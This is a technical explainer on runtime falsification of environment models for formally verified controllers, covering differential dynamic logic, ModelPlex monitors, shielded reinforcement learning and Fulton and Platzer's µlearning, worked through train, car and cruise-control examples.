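# Runtime falsification of environment models for controllers with safety guarantees

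## What does a controller's safety proof assume about its environment?

Runtime falsification of environment models is a method for keeping an automatic controller safe when its designers do not know exactly how its environment will behave. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification instead of relying on tests alone. Such a proof covers a controller only together with an environment model, which describes, usually in differential equations, how the world responds to the controller's actions. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposed using several environment models at once and discarding models during operation when observations contradict them. The method is needed because proofs about a single model have a gap, which a small example can show.

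### A train that must stop

A train runs along a track towards a point e that it must not pass, because the network's scheduler has cleared the line only that far. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use this train as their opening example. Its position is x and its speed is v. At every control cycle the driver, or a program in the driver's place, either brakes with deceleration B or accelerates with acceleration A. The choice then stands until the next cycle, which begins at most T seconds later. The safety claim is one formula:

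`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

If init holds at the start, then safe holds after any number of rounds, each consisting of a control decision (ctrl) followed by physical motion (plant). The square brackets stand for "after every possible run". For the train, the four parts are:

```
init:   A > 0, B > 0, T > 0 and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
ctrl:   (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v+AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
plant:  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
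safe:   x ≤ e
```

The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, which Platzer developed for hybrid systems, which mix the discrete steps of software with continuous motion. The parts ctrl and plant are hybrid programs, and a reader needs to know only a few constructs to understand them.

| Construct | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `a := −B` | assignment | gives the variable a the value −B |
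| `?F` | test | continues if F is true; otherwise the run ends and does not count |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | runs either α or β, with nothing to fix which |
| `α; β` | sequence | runs α, then β |
| `{x′ = f & Q}` | differential equation | lets x evolve for any length of time while Q stays true |
| `α*` | repetition | runs α any number of times, including none |

The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate if a test, called the guard, succeeds. The plant resets a clock and moves the train for at most T seconds, never backwards. Since the differential equation can stop at any moment up to T, the formula covers the instants between two decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

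The guard follows from the stopping distance. A train at speed v that brakes at rate B comes to rest after v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) on the way. If it accelerates instead, the next decision may be T seconds off. By then it has covered vT + AT²/2 and reached speed v + AT, and from that speed it needs another (v+AT)²/(2B) to stop. Accelerating is therefore acceptable only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v+AT)²/(2B) ≤ e − x.

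Suppose, for example, that A and B are both 1 m/s², T is one second, and the train is travelling at 20 m/s. Its stopping distance is 200 m, and the guard comes to 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 m. The train may accelerate if at least 241 m of track is left, but must brake if there is between 200 and 241 m.

Nobody can check an unlimited number of cycles one at a time, so the proof goes by induction and needs a loop invariant. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, give the three conditions for one: it holds at the start, it implies the safety property, and it still holds after a pass through the loop if it held before. The safety property x ≤ e fails the last condition, since a train one metre short of e at 20 m/s satisfies it and a moment later does not. What works is

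v²/(2B) ≤ e − x,

or in words, there is always enough track left to stop. It holds at the start because init contains it, and it implies x ≤ e because v²/(2B) is never negative. That leaves one pass through the loop. While the train brakes, x grows at rate v and v²/(2B) shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant and cannot cross e. While the train accelerates, both terms grow, so the sum is largest at the end of a full cycle. There it equals the very quantity that the guard has already compared with e. The guard is just the invariant, evaluated one cycle ahead.

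The braking case depends on the environment. If the brakes deliver only b instead of B, the sum x + v²/(2B) grows at rate v(1 − b/B) instead of staying constant, and the induction fails. Programming the controller more carefully cannot repair this. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, consider what could be wrong with each part of the formula. The safety property may be the wrong one, the initial condition may be so strict that nobody can switch the system on, and the real control software may differ from ctrl. Engineers can inspect all of these, but for the plant there is, as Platzer remarks, "no source code for physics", so they can only observe the real system and compare it with the model.

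### The actions a proof permits

The proof establishes a set of permitted actions for each state. The train may brake or accelerate where the guard holds, and may only brake elsewhere. The formula doesn't specify whether the train should accelerate when the guard allows it, so a train that brakes forever also satisfies it.

Fulton and Platzer use reinforcement learning to make the remaining choice. In this family of methods, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards. For the train, Feng and colleagues suggest a reward for speed, energy efficiency and passenger comfort. The proof holds however the agent makes this choice, so it covers the agent's poor early attempts as well as its finished policy.

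A shield restricts the agent to the permitted set of actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is not permitted, while a pre-shield gives the agent only permitted actions to choose from. The replacement is called the fallback action. For the train it is full braking, which ctrl permits in every state, so the shield always has a substitute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea of shielding to Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) and adds that when a shield overrides an action, the agent should learn from the executed action and not only from the one it proposed.

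Rewards alone do not reliably keep an agent safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small demonstration in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal across slippery ground next to lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training, while shielded agents had only a few violations and reached high reward early.

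A classical shield, which must exclude bad states altogether, also interferes as little as possible. Heck and colleagues note that it never blocks an agent whose behaviour already meets the safety requirement. However, they add that a shield enforces safety only within the model its designers assumed.

### Two monitors from one proof

A shield for the train could simply evaluate the guard. Checking whether the physics fits the model requires more than that, and Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives both checks from the proved model. The derivation starts from the condition that the model has at least one run leading from one measured state to the next. In differential dynamic logic, this condition is the formula ⟨ctrl; plant⟩(x = x⁺), where x stands for all values before the run, x⁺ for all values after it, and the angle brackets mean "after at least one run".

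Evaluating that formula on board would mean solving differential equations and searching through choices within a fraction of a second. ModelPlex simplifies the formula beforehand with a theorem prover (a program that constructs and checks formal proofs). The prover works through the hybrid program symbolically, turning a choice into an "or", an assignment into an equation between old and new values, and a test into a condition on the old state. It replaces a differential equation with its solution if one is known, and removes whatever it can prove for all states. The rest is arithmetic on measured values, which is quick to evaluate while the system runs.

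Mitsch and Platzer work this out for a water tank that must not overflow. The same pattern applied to the train gives a controller monitor, the runtime check that a proposed action is one the safety proof covers:

`a⁺ = −B, or (a⁺ = A and x + vT + AT²/2 + (v+AT)²/(2B) ≤ e)`

The model monitor checks that an observed change of state is one the model permits. It consists of the condition above together with

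`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T,  v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺,  x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2,  v ≥ 0,  v⁺ ≥ 0`

Mitsch and Platzer warn against writing these formulas by hand, even though they look easy. Their tank model also contains t := 0, which a hasty reader would turn into the condition t⁺ = 0. That would be wrong, because the clock has been running since the reset. Conditions such as v ≥ 0 need checking at both ends of the interval. The equations also assume perfect sensors, and any real model monitor needs some tolerance for effects the model leaves out.

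A train standing still with its brakes on fails the model monitor's check as soon as time passes, because v + a⁺t⁺ is then negative while the measured speed is zero. The plant has no run in which a braked train stands still while time passes. Nothing dangerous has happened, which shows that a mismatch between model and world need not be a hazard. A third control choice, a := 0 for a stationary train, would cover the case.

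Fulton and Platzer define the model monitor so that if it returns true, the model permits the transition. This implication is enough for safety, but discarding a model also requires the converse, that whenever the monitor returns false, the model forbids the transition. ModelPlex sometimes produces a condition equivalent to the original formula and sometimes a stricter one, which can reject a transition that the model allows. For the train, both implications hold because motion under constant acceleration has an exact solution. For plants without such a solution, someone has to check that the converse holds.

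### How late a mismatch shows

The controller monitor acts before a control decision is carried out. If the agent requests acceleration with too little track left, the shield discards the request and brakes. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that replacing the action at this point preserves the invariant. The proof still assumes that the plant behaves as modeled. In his slides, Platzer describes the controller monitor as making unverified control software safe "in perfect environments".

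The model monitor does test the plant, but only through effects that have already occurred. Suppose the rails are wet and the brakes achieve 0.8 m/s² where the model has B = 1. The train is travelling at 20 m/s with exactly 241 m left, and the agent requests acceleration. The controller monitor returns true, which is correct under its formula. A second later the train is travelling at 21 m/s with 220.5 m left. The model monitor also returns true, because the train accelerated as modelled and the brakes have not yet been used. The train then brakes for one second, which slows it to 20.2 m/s where the model allows only 20, and the model monitor returns false for the first time. The train now has 199.9 m of track left but needs 255 m to stop on these rails. It will pass e by about 55 m whatever the controller does, even though x ≤ e still holds by a wide margin when the monitor returns false.

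Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the system may already be unsafe by the time the model monitor detects a deviation. Their 2018 paper includes a recovery theorem for such cases, but it requires the fallback action to start from the last state before the violation. A computer program can sometimes return to an earlier state after an error, but for a physical system, as Mitsch and Platzer put it, "there is no way of reverting time". The monitor can also miss deviations between measurements, because it compares states only when they are sampled.

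Monitoring a simpler condition would not help. A monitor for x ≤ e returns false only after the train has passed e. A monitor for the invariant returns false only after the train has lost the room to stop that the proof relies on, and from then on the proof no longer covers anything the controller does.

ModelPlex's prediction monitor is a partial remedy. Before an action takes effect, the monitor checks whether any deviation from the plant model, up to a stated size, could break the invariant before the next cycle. With a tolerance wide enough to include wet rails, it would have blocked the acceleration at 241 m. But the engineers have to set the tolerance in advance, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible for a system that may be arbitrarily far from its model.

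### Two meanings of falsification

The wet-rail measurement falsifies the model with B = 1. In testing, however, falsification usually means searching for inputs that make a system violate its specification. Fulton and Platzer cite Akazaki and colleagues, who use deep reinforcement learning to find such defects in models of cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control. For the train, engineers would take the simulation as accurate and test the design by trying out speeds and sequences of commands until one of them carried the simulated train past e.

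In runtime falsification, the system rules out an environment model when it observes a transition that no run of the model could produce. Fulton and Platzer's method uses this kind of falsification and does not search for crashes. One braking measurement of 0.8, if accurate, is enough to rule out a braking rate of B = 1, but the preceding second of acceleration did not support B = 1, because it fits every possible braking rate equally well.

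### The trouble with relying on one model

An engineer who must choose one model before the train runs has to assume something about the brakes. With B = 1, the guard is permissive and the train runs quickly on dry rails, but on wet rails it overruns e by 55 m. The proof is still mathematically correct, but its model no longer describes this train. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes an earlier method called justified speculative control, in which an agent that detects a violation gives up on efficiency and tries to learn a way back to states that the model covers.

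The engineer can instead assume the worst and model the brakes as delivering some unknown deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s². The proof still works with 0.5 in place of B, because stronger braking only adds to the margin, and it now holds on both wet and dry rails. However, the guard at 20 m/s rises from 241 m to 461.5 m, so on a dry day the train has to start braking some 220 m earlier than its brakes require. The initial condition tightens too. The proof no longer covers a train that starts at that speed with 300 m of clear track, even though it could stop in 200 m on dry rails. Fulton and Platzer call worst-case analyses sufficient for safety but "often overly conservative", and Feng and colleagues warn that a shield built on a conservative model can make a system overly cautious. A second or two of braking would reveal what the rails are like that day, but the guard cannot use that measurement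 because the engineer fixed its braking rate at design time.

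## How can a controller stay safe when several models might be true?

Model update learning, which Fulton and Platzer write as µlearning, lets the controller use such a measurement. The engineers prove several models at design time, each with its own braking rate and therefore its own guard. At first the train must satisfy every guard, but the controller drops a guard once a measurement contradicts its model.

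### One cycle of the algorithm

The algorithm needs a finite set of models, each with a controller monitor and a model monitor. It also needs a list of actions and a reinforcement learning agent of any kind. In outline it runs like this:

```
M := all candidate models
s := measured starting state
repeat until the task ends:
  1. if there was a previous action, remove from M every model whose
     model monitor rejects (previous state, previous action, s)
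  2. allowed := the actions that pass, in state s, the controller
     monitor of every model in M
  3. action := the agent's choice from allowed
  4. carry out the action, then measure the new s and the reward
  5. let the agent learn from the result
```

Step 1 does nothing in the first cycle because there is no earlier action to judge. From the second cycle on, it checks each candidate model against what the train has just done and permanently removes any that fail. Step 2 then keeps only the actions permitted under every remaining model. The agent chooses from these actions, which makes this a pre-shield. Because models are removed before the agent chooses, each measurement affects the next decision.

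Fulton and Platzer leave steps 3 and 5 unspecified, so the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds little computation. With three models and two actions, a cycle takes at most three evaluations of a model monitor and six of a controller monitor, all plain arithmetic.

The models must share one list of actions, so the train formula needs a small change. It modeled braking as the assignment a := −B, which would be a different action in each model. The driver has only one brake lever and doesn't know how strongly it will slow the train, so the unknown rate belongs in the plant. The controller sets a command to "brake" or "accelerate", and the plant turns it into v′ = −B or v′ = A. All the models then have the same two commands and differ only in what braking does.

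*Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used a first version of the algorithm for a somewhat different purpose. The logic is the same, but the candidate models describe driving situations, such as following a lane or crossing an intersection, and the car has to find out which situation it is in.

### A train with three possible braking rates

Suppose the train is travelling at v = 10 m/s with 60 m of track left before e. Control cycles last T = 1 s, and the engine accelerates the train at A = 2 m/s². The brakes slow it at 4, 2 or 1 m/s², depending on the rails, and the engineers have proved a model for each rate. All measurements are exact.

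The guard requires enough room to accelerate for one second and then stop. In that second the train covers 10 + 1 = 11 m and reaches 12 m/s, so it needs 11 + 12²/(2B) = 11 + 72/B metres in all.

| Candidate | Track needed to accelerate | Verdict with 60 m left | Speed after 1 s of braking | Track left after 1 s of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 4 | 29 m | may accelerate | 6 m/s | 52 m |
| B = 2 | 47 m | may accelerate | 8 m/s | 51 m |
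| B = 1 | 83 m | must brake | 9 m/s | 50.5 m |

The third model rules out acceleration, so the controller must brake. A majority vote would have chosen to accelerate, and so would a controller that used the average braking rate of about 2.3 m/s², for which 42 m is enough. If the true rate were 1 m/s², the train would then have reached 12 m/s with 49 m left. It needs 72 m to stop from that speed, so it would have run 23 m past e.

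The train brakes for a second, and the speedometer then reads 8 m/s with 51 m left. The model with B = 4 permits only 6 m/s after this action and the model with B = 1 permits only 9 m/s, so both leave the set. The guard for the remaining model, B = 2, requires 8 + 1 + 10²/(2·2) = 34 m, so the train may accelerate. If the measurement had not ruled out B = 1, the train would need 59 m, more than the 51 m left, and would have to keep braking.

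A reading of 9 m/s would have left only B = 1. Accelerating would then need 70.5 m, more than the 50.5 m available, so the train would brake again and stop safely in 40.5 m. The algorithm only had to choose an action that would be safe whichever reading came.

Braking happened to be informative here, but the basic algorithm does not prioritize informative actions. Accelerating would not have distinguished between the three models, because they all predict 12 m/s for that action.

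### The safety theorem

Fulton and Platzer call a candidate model m* accurate if it has the form init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe, it has a proof, and whenever its ctrl permits an action in some state, its plant permits the environment's actual response. They prove that if the initial candidate set contains an accurate model, every state the process reaches satisfies safe.

The proof is by induction over the control cycles. Let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be the measured states, Uᵢ the action taken in Sᵢ, and Mᵢ the candidate set at that moment. The induction hypothesis is that m* belongs to Mᵢ and has a run that leads from S₀ to Sᵢ.

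At the start, m* belongs to M₀ by assumption, and the run with no repetitions leads from S₀ to S₀. Suppose both parts hold in cycle i.

1. The action Uᵢ has passed the controller monitor of every model in Mᵢ. Since m* is one of them, the ctrl of m* permits Uᵢ in Sᵢ.
2. Because m* is accurate, its plant permits the response of the environment, which is Sᵢ₊₁.
3. The model m* therefore has a run from Sᵢ to Sᵢ₊₁. Attached to the earlier run from S₀ to Sᵢ, it gives a run from S₀ to Sᵢ₊₁.
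4. The model monitor of m* accepts the transition, since m* permits it, and so m* stays in the set.

Both parts then hold in cycle i + 1, and so in every cycle. If S₀ satisfies the initial condition of m*, then every Sᵢ is safe, because each Sᵢ is the end of a run from S₀, and the proof of m* shows that all such runs end in a safe state.

The controller never needs to know which candidate is m*. It obeys all of them, and that includes the right one.

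The safety argument also does not depend on removing wrong models. Fulton and Platzer's formal conditions for a µlearning process require keeping a model if its monitor accepts the last transition, but do not require removing one if its monitor rejects it. A controller that kept all three braking models forever would still satisfy the theorem, but it would always be bound by the worst-case guard, the one for B = 1. Safety comes from taking only actions that the proofs for all the retained models allow, and falsifying models gives the controller more actions to choose from.

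The argument in Fulton and Platzer's preprint needs some repair in its details. It carries forward the claim that Sᵢ is safe, whereas the proof above carries forward a run from S₀. Safety alone is too weak to carry forward, for the same reason that x ≤ e could not serve as the train's loop invariant. The printed definition also has an indexing error that pairs each action with the state before the one in which the controller carries it out. The published algorithm listing pairs them correctly.

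The theorem applies to the measured states. It also applies between measurements if the real motion follows the plant equations throughout each cycle, not just at the end.

### What has to be true at the start

The last step of the proof assumed that S₀ satisfies the initial condition of m*. Fulton and Platzer begin their proof by stating that S₀ is safe "by the definition" of a process with an accurate model, but none of the three conditions in that definition concerns the starting state.

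The theorem is false without the missing condition, which is that the first state must satisfy init. For example, a train moving at 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If the train is 10 m from e and the candidate set includes the model with B = 4, that model is accurate and its controller monitor permits braking, but the train still passes e. The omission looks like an oversight, since Fulton and Platzer included the condition when they defined a learning process for a single model in 2018. The 2019 paper also allows several tasks in a row, provided each task ends in a state from which the next can safely start.

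Nobody knows at the start which candidate model is accurate, so the starting state has to satisfy the initial conditions of all of them. At 10 m/s the train still needs the worst-case 50 m of clear track, because one of the models has B = 1. The guarantee doesn't cover a train that starts with 40 m of track, even on dry rails, because no measurement has yet ruled out that model.

### What it takes for the accurate model to be in the set, and to stay there

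If the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², none of the three models is accurate. The train then needs 62.5 m to stop from 10 m/s but has only 60 m, even though all three initial conditions hold. After one second of braking, the speedometer reads 9.2 m/s, which rules out all three models, but by then the train is already certain to pass e.

The algorithm also runs out of candidates when the true braking rate lies between them. With B = 1.5, the reading after one second is 8.5 m/s, which matches no candidate, so the algorithm has no proof to rely on. Real brakes can deliver any rate within a range, and no program can check infinitely many models one by one. Fulton and Platzer suggest either limiting the parameters to a list of discrete values or adding a procedure that identifies the parameter from data. With a discrete list, the true value will usually fall between two entries, so the models have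 to permit small deviations for one of them to be accurate.

A model can be accurate without making an exact prediction. For example, a model in which the brakes deliver some unknown rate between 1 and 4 m/s² is accurate for a train that brakes at 2 m/s². Adding this model to the set as a precaution would keep the train under the strictest guard permanently, because the model's guard has to allow for a rate of 1 m/s² and no reading between 6 and 9 m/s can contradict the model. A candidate is useful to the method only if some observation could remove it when it is wrong.

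Step 4 of the proof requires the model monitor of m* to accept every transition that m* permits, but ModelPlex can produce stricter monitors, which give false alarms. In Fulton and Platzer's earlier single-model method, a false alarm allows the agent to choose an action that has not been proved safe as its next action. In µlearning, a false alarm can remove the accurate model, and from then on only wrong models constrain the controller. The three braking models have exact monitors, so this cannot happen while the train is moving.

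### An action that all candidates permit

Step 2 of the algorithm can also fail to find an action even when candidate models remain. Fulton and Platzer exclude this case by defining a µlearning process as one in which every state has at least one action that all remaining models permit. They assume this property rather than derive it from the proofs of the individual models. It holds for the train because every model's controller permits braking in every state.

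It can fail for a car that has to avoid an obstacle. The car is travelling down the middle of a road at 10 m/s, 20 m from a point where the road narrows. An obstacle will block one half of the road there, coming from the left (model L) or the right (model R). The car makes one decision per second. It can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m to stop, and it can steer into either half of the road as long as at least 5 m remain.

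It is straightforward to prove a controller safe under either model alone. Under L, the car may drive on as long as it can still steer right afterwards, and under R as long as it can still steer left. At 20 m, both controllers permit the car to drive on, because it will be 10 m away at the next decision and steering needs only 5 m. If the car drives on and has still not seen the obstacle a second later, both models remain candidates and it can no longer stop in time. It may then only steer right under L and only steer left under R, so no action is permitted under both models.

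Neither proof contains an error. Together they establish

for every model m there is an action a that is safe under m,

while the algorithm needs

there is an action a that is safe under every model m.

The second statement implies the first, but not the other way round. The car got into this position by following the algorithm, since driving on at 20 m was safe under L and under R. Each proof relied on an escape that is ruled out under the other model. At 10 m the process no longer meets the definition, so this does not contradict the theorem, but the car is still moving at 10 m/s and there is nothing to choose from in step 3.

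To prevent this, the engineers can prove that one fallback action works for all the models. For a single model, *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which presents a verified compiler for controllers, requires the fallback action to pass the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. For µlearning, the same action must meet this condition in each model. This is enough because the current state satisfies the invariant of every remaining candidate, since the starting state satisfied that candidate's initial condition and its model monitor has accepted every transition since.

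In the obstacle example, L and R have different fallback actions. The engineers could strengthen both invariants to require that the car can always stop before the narrow point. Braking is then a fallback action in both models. The drawback is that the car now has to brake at 20 m, because driving on would leave it only 10 m to stop.

Even if there is an action that every model allows, it may be a poor one. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer call the requirement to satisfy every model "often restrictive" and give this as a reason to try to remove wrong models quickly.

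### The cruise control test

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep it clear of the car in front. The model consists of two equations:

pos′ = vel,  vel′ = p · acc

Here pos and vel are the position and speed of one car relative to the other, acc is the relative acceleration that the controller commands, and p is an unknown multiplier. If p is 0.5, the car brakes half as hard as commanded. As with the train, the unknown is in the plant, and the actions are the same in all candidate models.

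Training ran for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps. The value of p was selected at random for each episode and stayed constant within it. Observations in one episode could rule out a value that was the true one in the next, so the full candidate set has to be restored at the start of each episode.

The comparison was with justified speculative control, Fulton and Platzer's method from the year before, which uses only one model. It restricts the agent to actions proved safe as long as the model monitor accepts the latest transition. After a rejection, the agent may take any action. The method worked well when its model was right. In the 2018 tests, Q-learning (a basic reinforcement learning algorithm) trained for 1,000 steps without a shield and produced a policy that crashed from 10,644 starting positions. With the shield, the trained policy crashed from none. An unknown multiplier is much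 harder for the method to handle. If the model assumes p = 1 and the true value is different, nearly every transition in which the car brakes or accelerates contradicts the model, and each contradiction lifts the restriction on the agent's next action.

Over the 1,000 episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while the earlier method had 204. Fulton and Platzer also report that µlearning collected substantially more reward.

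The theorem predicts no crashes when the true multiplier is among the candidates, so the result mainly confirms that the program implements the mathematics correctly. The comparison with the earlier method was also uneven, because the µlearning controller's designers knew that the error would be a multiplier on acceleration and built their models to match, while the earlier method had no such information. The crash count doesn't measure the value of discarding models, because a worst-case controller, which keeps every value of p to the end, should also have had no crashes. Measuring what falsification adds would require comparing the rewards of these two controllers, but the published test did not include a worst-case controller.

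Fulton and Platzer tested their approach only in simulation. The proofs concern continuous motion, but the simulation used a discretised version of the models, which they describe as conservative. They also translated the monitors by hand from the C code that ModelPlex produces into Python. No theorem covers this translation, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed, and the proofs would then no longer apply to the program.

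### What a verified compiler would add

Fulton and Platzer point to VeriPhy, a compiler by Bohrer and colleagues, as a way to address the gaps left by discretisation and hand translation. It translates a proved hybrid program into machine code, with a further proof for each stage of the compilation.

Such a compiler is hard to build because a monitor is a formula about real numbers. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a short summary of the VeriPhy work, gives this as the reason ModelPlex's monitors are not obviously executable. A processor stores only finitely many digits, and a rounding error in a guard could let an unsafe action through. VeriPhy therefore represents each quantity by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For instance, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, then x < x + y is unknown, because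 y might be zero. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation returns true or false, the exact calculation agrees.

The finished program first checks the initial condition, which enforces the premise missing from the 2019 definition. In each cycle it gets an action from an unverified controller, substitutes the fallback action if the controller monitor doesn't return true, and compares the next sensor readings with the plant. Bohrer and colleagues ran it on a small wheeled robot that drove at up to 25 cm/s towards an obstacle 75 cm away. In one version, the unverified controller sped up near the obstacle. The fallback action took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The guarantee still depends on some unproved parts, including the sensor drivers and the software that decides real arithmetic.

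VeriPhy handles one model at a time. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer listed combining compilers like VeriPhy with guarantees for learning as future work. Two of VeriPhy's design choices would have to change for µlearning.

VeriPhy treats an unknown result from either monitor as a failed check. With a single model, this is the cautious choice because it raises the alarm early. With several candidates, an unknown result from a model monitor might concern the accurate model, and removing that model would invalidate the safety guarantee. A compiled version of µlearning would therefore have to refuse an action when the controller monitor returns unknown, but keep a model when its model monitor does.

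The other is the plant monitor, which is looser than the model monitor in the train example. Real sensor readings always deviate a little from the exact solution of the equations, so Bohrer and colleagues check only whether the motion stays within a wider region that the safety proof relies on. For the train, a plant monitor might check just the invariant, that there is enough track left to stop. At 8 m/s with 51 m left, the three braking models need 8, 16 and 32 m, so all three would pass and remain candidates. The train would stay safe but would still have to brake as if B were 1.

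## Where do the candidate models and their proofs come from?

The train with three possible braking rates needs three proved models before it can run. No program can find such proofs for every controller and every set of equations, because the general problem is undecidable. Developers have to combine their own work with automatic search, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*. Repeating that work would be wasteful when two models differ only in a number or a single term, so Fulton and Platzer write one model with its proof and generate others by changing the model and proof together.

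### Updates that carry the proof along

A verification-preserving model update is a map

(φ, e) ↦ (ψ, f).

Here φ is the formula for the old model, in the form init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe, and e is a script that proves φ. The update returns the formula ψ for a new model and a script f that proves ψ.

A proof script is a short program that directs a theorem prover. Fulton and Platzer use a prover called KeYmaera X and write its scripts in a language called Bellerophon. They print one for a car that has to stop before an obstacle. For the train it becomes

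`implyR(1); loop(e − x ≥ v²/(2B), 1); onAll(master)`

The command `implyR` turns the initial condition into an assumption. The command `loop` starts the induction with the given invariant, and the last command runs the prover's automatic procedure on each of the three conditions that a loop invariant has to meet. (The printed script subtracts the two positions the wrong way round for an obstacle ahead of the car.)

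Only the invariant in this script is specific to the train, so an update can rewrite the invariant and rerun the script on the changed model. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) states that adapting a proof along with its model depends on having such a script.

Engineers don't have to trust the program that performs the update, because KeYmaera X checks every step of the new proof. According to Platzer, the part of KeYmaera X that has to be correct is less than 2,000 lines long. If an update computes a guard that is too weak, the script fails and the engineers have one fewer candidate, but they don't get a false proof.

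The check requires only that f prove ψ, so the definition, read literally, would admit an update that replaces every model with a trivially safe one. Fulton and Platzer's description adds that the new controller must preserve the original model's safety property, but no requirement of this kind can ensure that the new equations describe a real train.

### Equations from evidence, guards from deduction

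The plant is an assumption about the world that nobody can deduce from the safety goal, whereas the controller's guards follow from the plant and the safety goal together. Many of Fulton and Platzer's updates therefore first change the plant's equations, based on recorded data or a deviation that the designers expect, and then derive the control logic from the new equations.

Platzer describes how a proof attempt leads to the guard. If the train's controller may accelerate at any time, the proof cannot be completed, because nothing ensures that the train can still stop after a cycle of acceleration. The proof succeeds once the controller tests for this before accelerating. Since the prover is sound, no proof can succeed while a necessary condition is missing.

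The two stages can fail in different ways. A measured deceleration of 0.8 m/s² on wet rails might suggest the plant equation v′ = −0.8 for braking. The guard is then calculated from that equation, and the prover will catch a mistake in it. The prover cannot determine whether the brakes will deliver 0.8 m/s² tomorrow, because that depends on the physical rails and brakes.

Fulton and Platzer allow model updates during operation but recommend running them at design time, because producing a new model and proof takes a lot of computation. They publish five general updates, along with plain parameter instantiation.

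| Update | Equations | Controller guard | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter instantiation | numbers replace symbols such as B | same replacement | same replacement in the script |
| Automatic parameter instantiation | same, but a program finds the parameters | same replacement | same, with values that respect the initial conditions |
| Replace worst-case bounds with approximations | unchanged | series approximations replace worst-case values | an added step on each branch shows that the approximations are valid bounds |
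| Add disturbance term | v′ = a becomes v′ = a + d | allows for the worst d | new invariant and new arithmetic |
| Static obstacle to moving obstacle | the obstacle gains equations of motion | distance from a point becomes distance from a whole circle | added facts about circular motion |
| Learn linear dynamics | found by a search through data | derived from the solutions | new script, one branch per control choice |

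### Putting numbers in place of symbols

Parameter instantiation is enough to produce the three braking models. The engineers prove the train safe once, with B as a symbol for any positive braking rate. The update then replaces B with 4, 2 or 1 throughout the model and the proof script. With B = 2, for example, the invariant becomes e − x ≥ v²/4. A statement that holds for every positive B holds for each of these values, so the proofs need no new ideas.

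The automatic version has to identify which symbols are parameters. In the train model, x, v and t change according to differential equations and the controller sets a, so the parameters are A, B, T and e. The update also looks for the initial conditions that restrict each parameter. For example, it should accept B = 2 but reject B = 0, because init requires B > 0 and the stopping distance v²/(2B) is undefined at zero.

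### A disturbance on the train

Real brakes do not deliver exactly the same deceleration in every cycle. Fulton and Platzer's disturbance update adds a term d to the acceleration, which stays constant within a cycle and may change between cycles. If its size is at most D, the train model becomes

```
init:   A > 0, T > 0, 0 ≤ D < B and x + v²/(2(B−D)) ≤ e
ctrl:   (a := −B) ∪ (?guard; a := A)
dist:   d := ∗; ?(−D ≤ d ≤ D)
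plant:  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a + d, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
safe:   x ≤ e
```

The new assignment `d := ∗` gives d an arbitrary value, and the test after it keeps only values between −D and D. D must be less than B, because otherwise the disturbance could cancel the brakes completely.

The controller chooses its action before d takes a value, so the guard has to hold for every possible d. In the worst case, the train accelerates at A + D for a full cycle. It covers vT + (A+D)T²/2, reaches speed v + (A+D)T, and then slows at only B − D. The guard is therefore

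vT + (A+D)T²/2 + (v + (A+D)T)²/(2(B−D)) ≤ e − x.

In the script, the invariant changes from x + v²/(2B) ≤ e to x + v²/(2(B−D)) ≤ e. The new invariant still holds at the start and implies x ≤ e for the same reasons as before, but proving that a pass through the loop preserves it takes a different argument.

Without a disturbance, x + v²/(2B) stayed constant during braking. With one, it grows at the rate

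v + v(d − B)/B = vd/B,

which is positive whenever the train is moving and d is positive. The old invariant can thus fail. The new sum x + v²/(2(B−D)) changes at the rate

v + v(d − B)/(B − D) = −v(D − d)/(B − D).

This is never positive, because d is at most D and D is less than B. The braking step used to show that the sum stays constant, and now shows that it never grows. For acceleration, the sum is at most its value after a full cycle with d = D, which the guard has already compared with e.

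Allowing for a disturbance increases the distance the train needs before it may accelerate. At 10 m/s, with A = B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, it needs 47 m with no disturbance, 52.4 m with D = 0.2 and 63.3 m with D = 0.5. A train with 60 m of track left may accelerate in the first two cases but must brake in the third.

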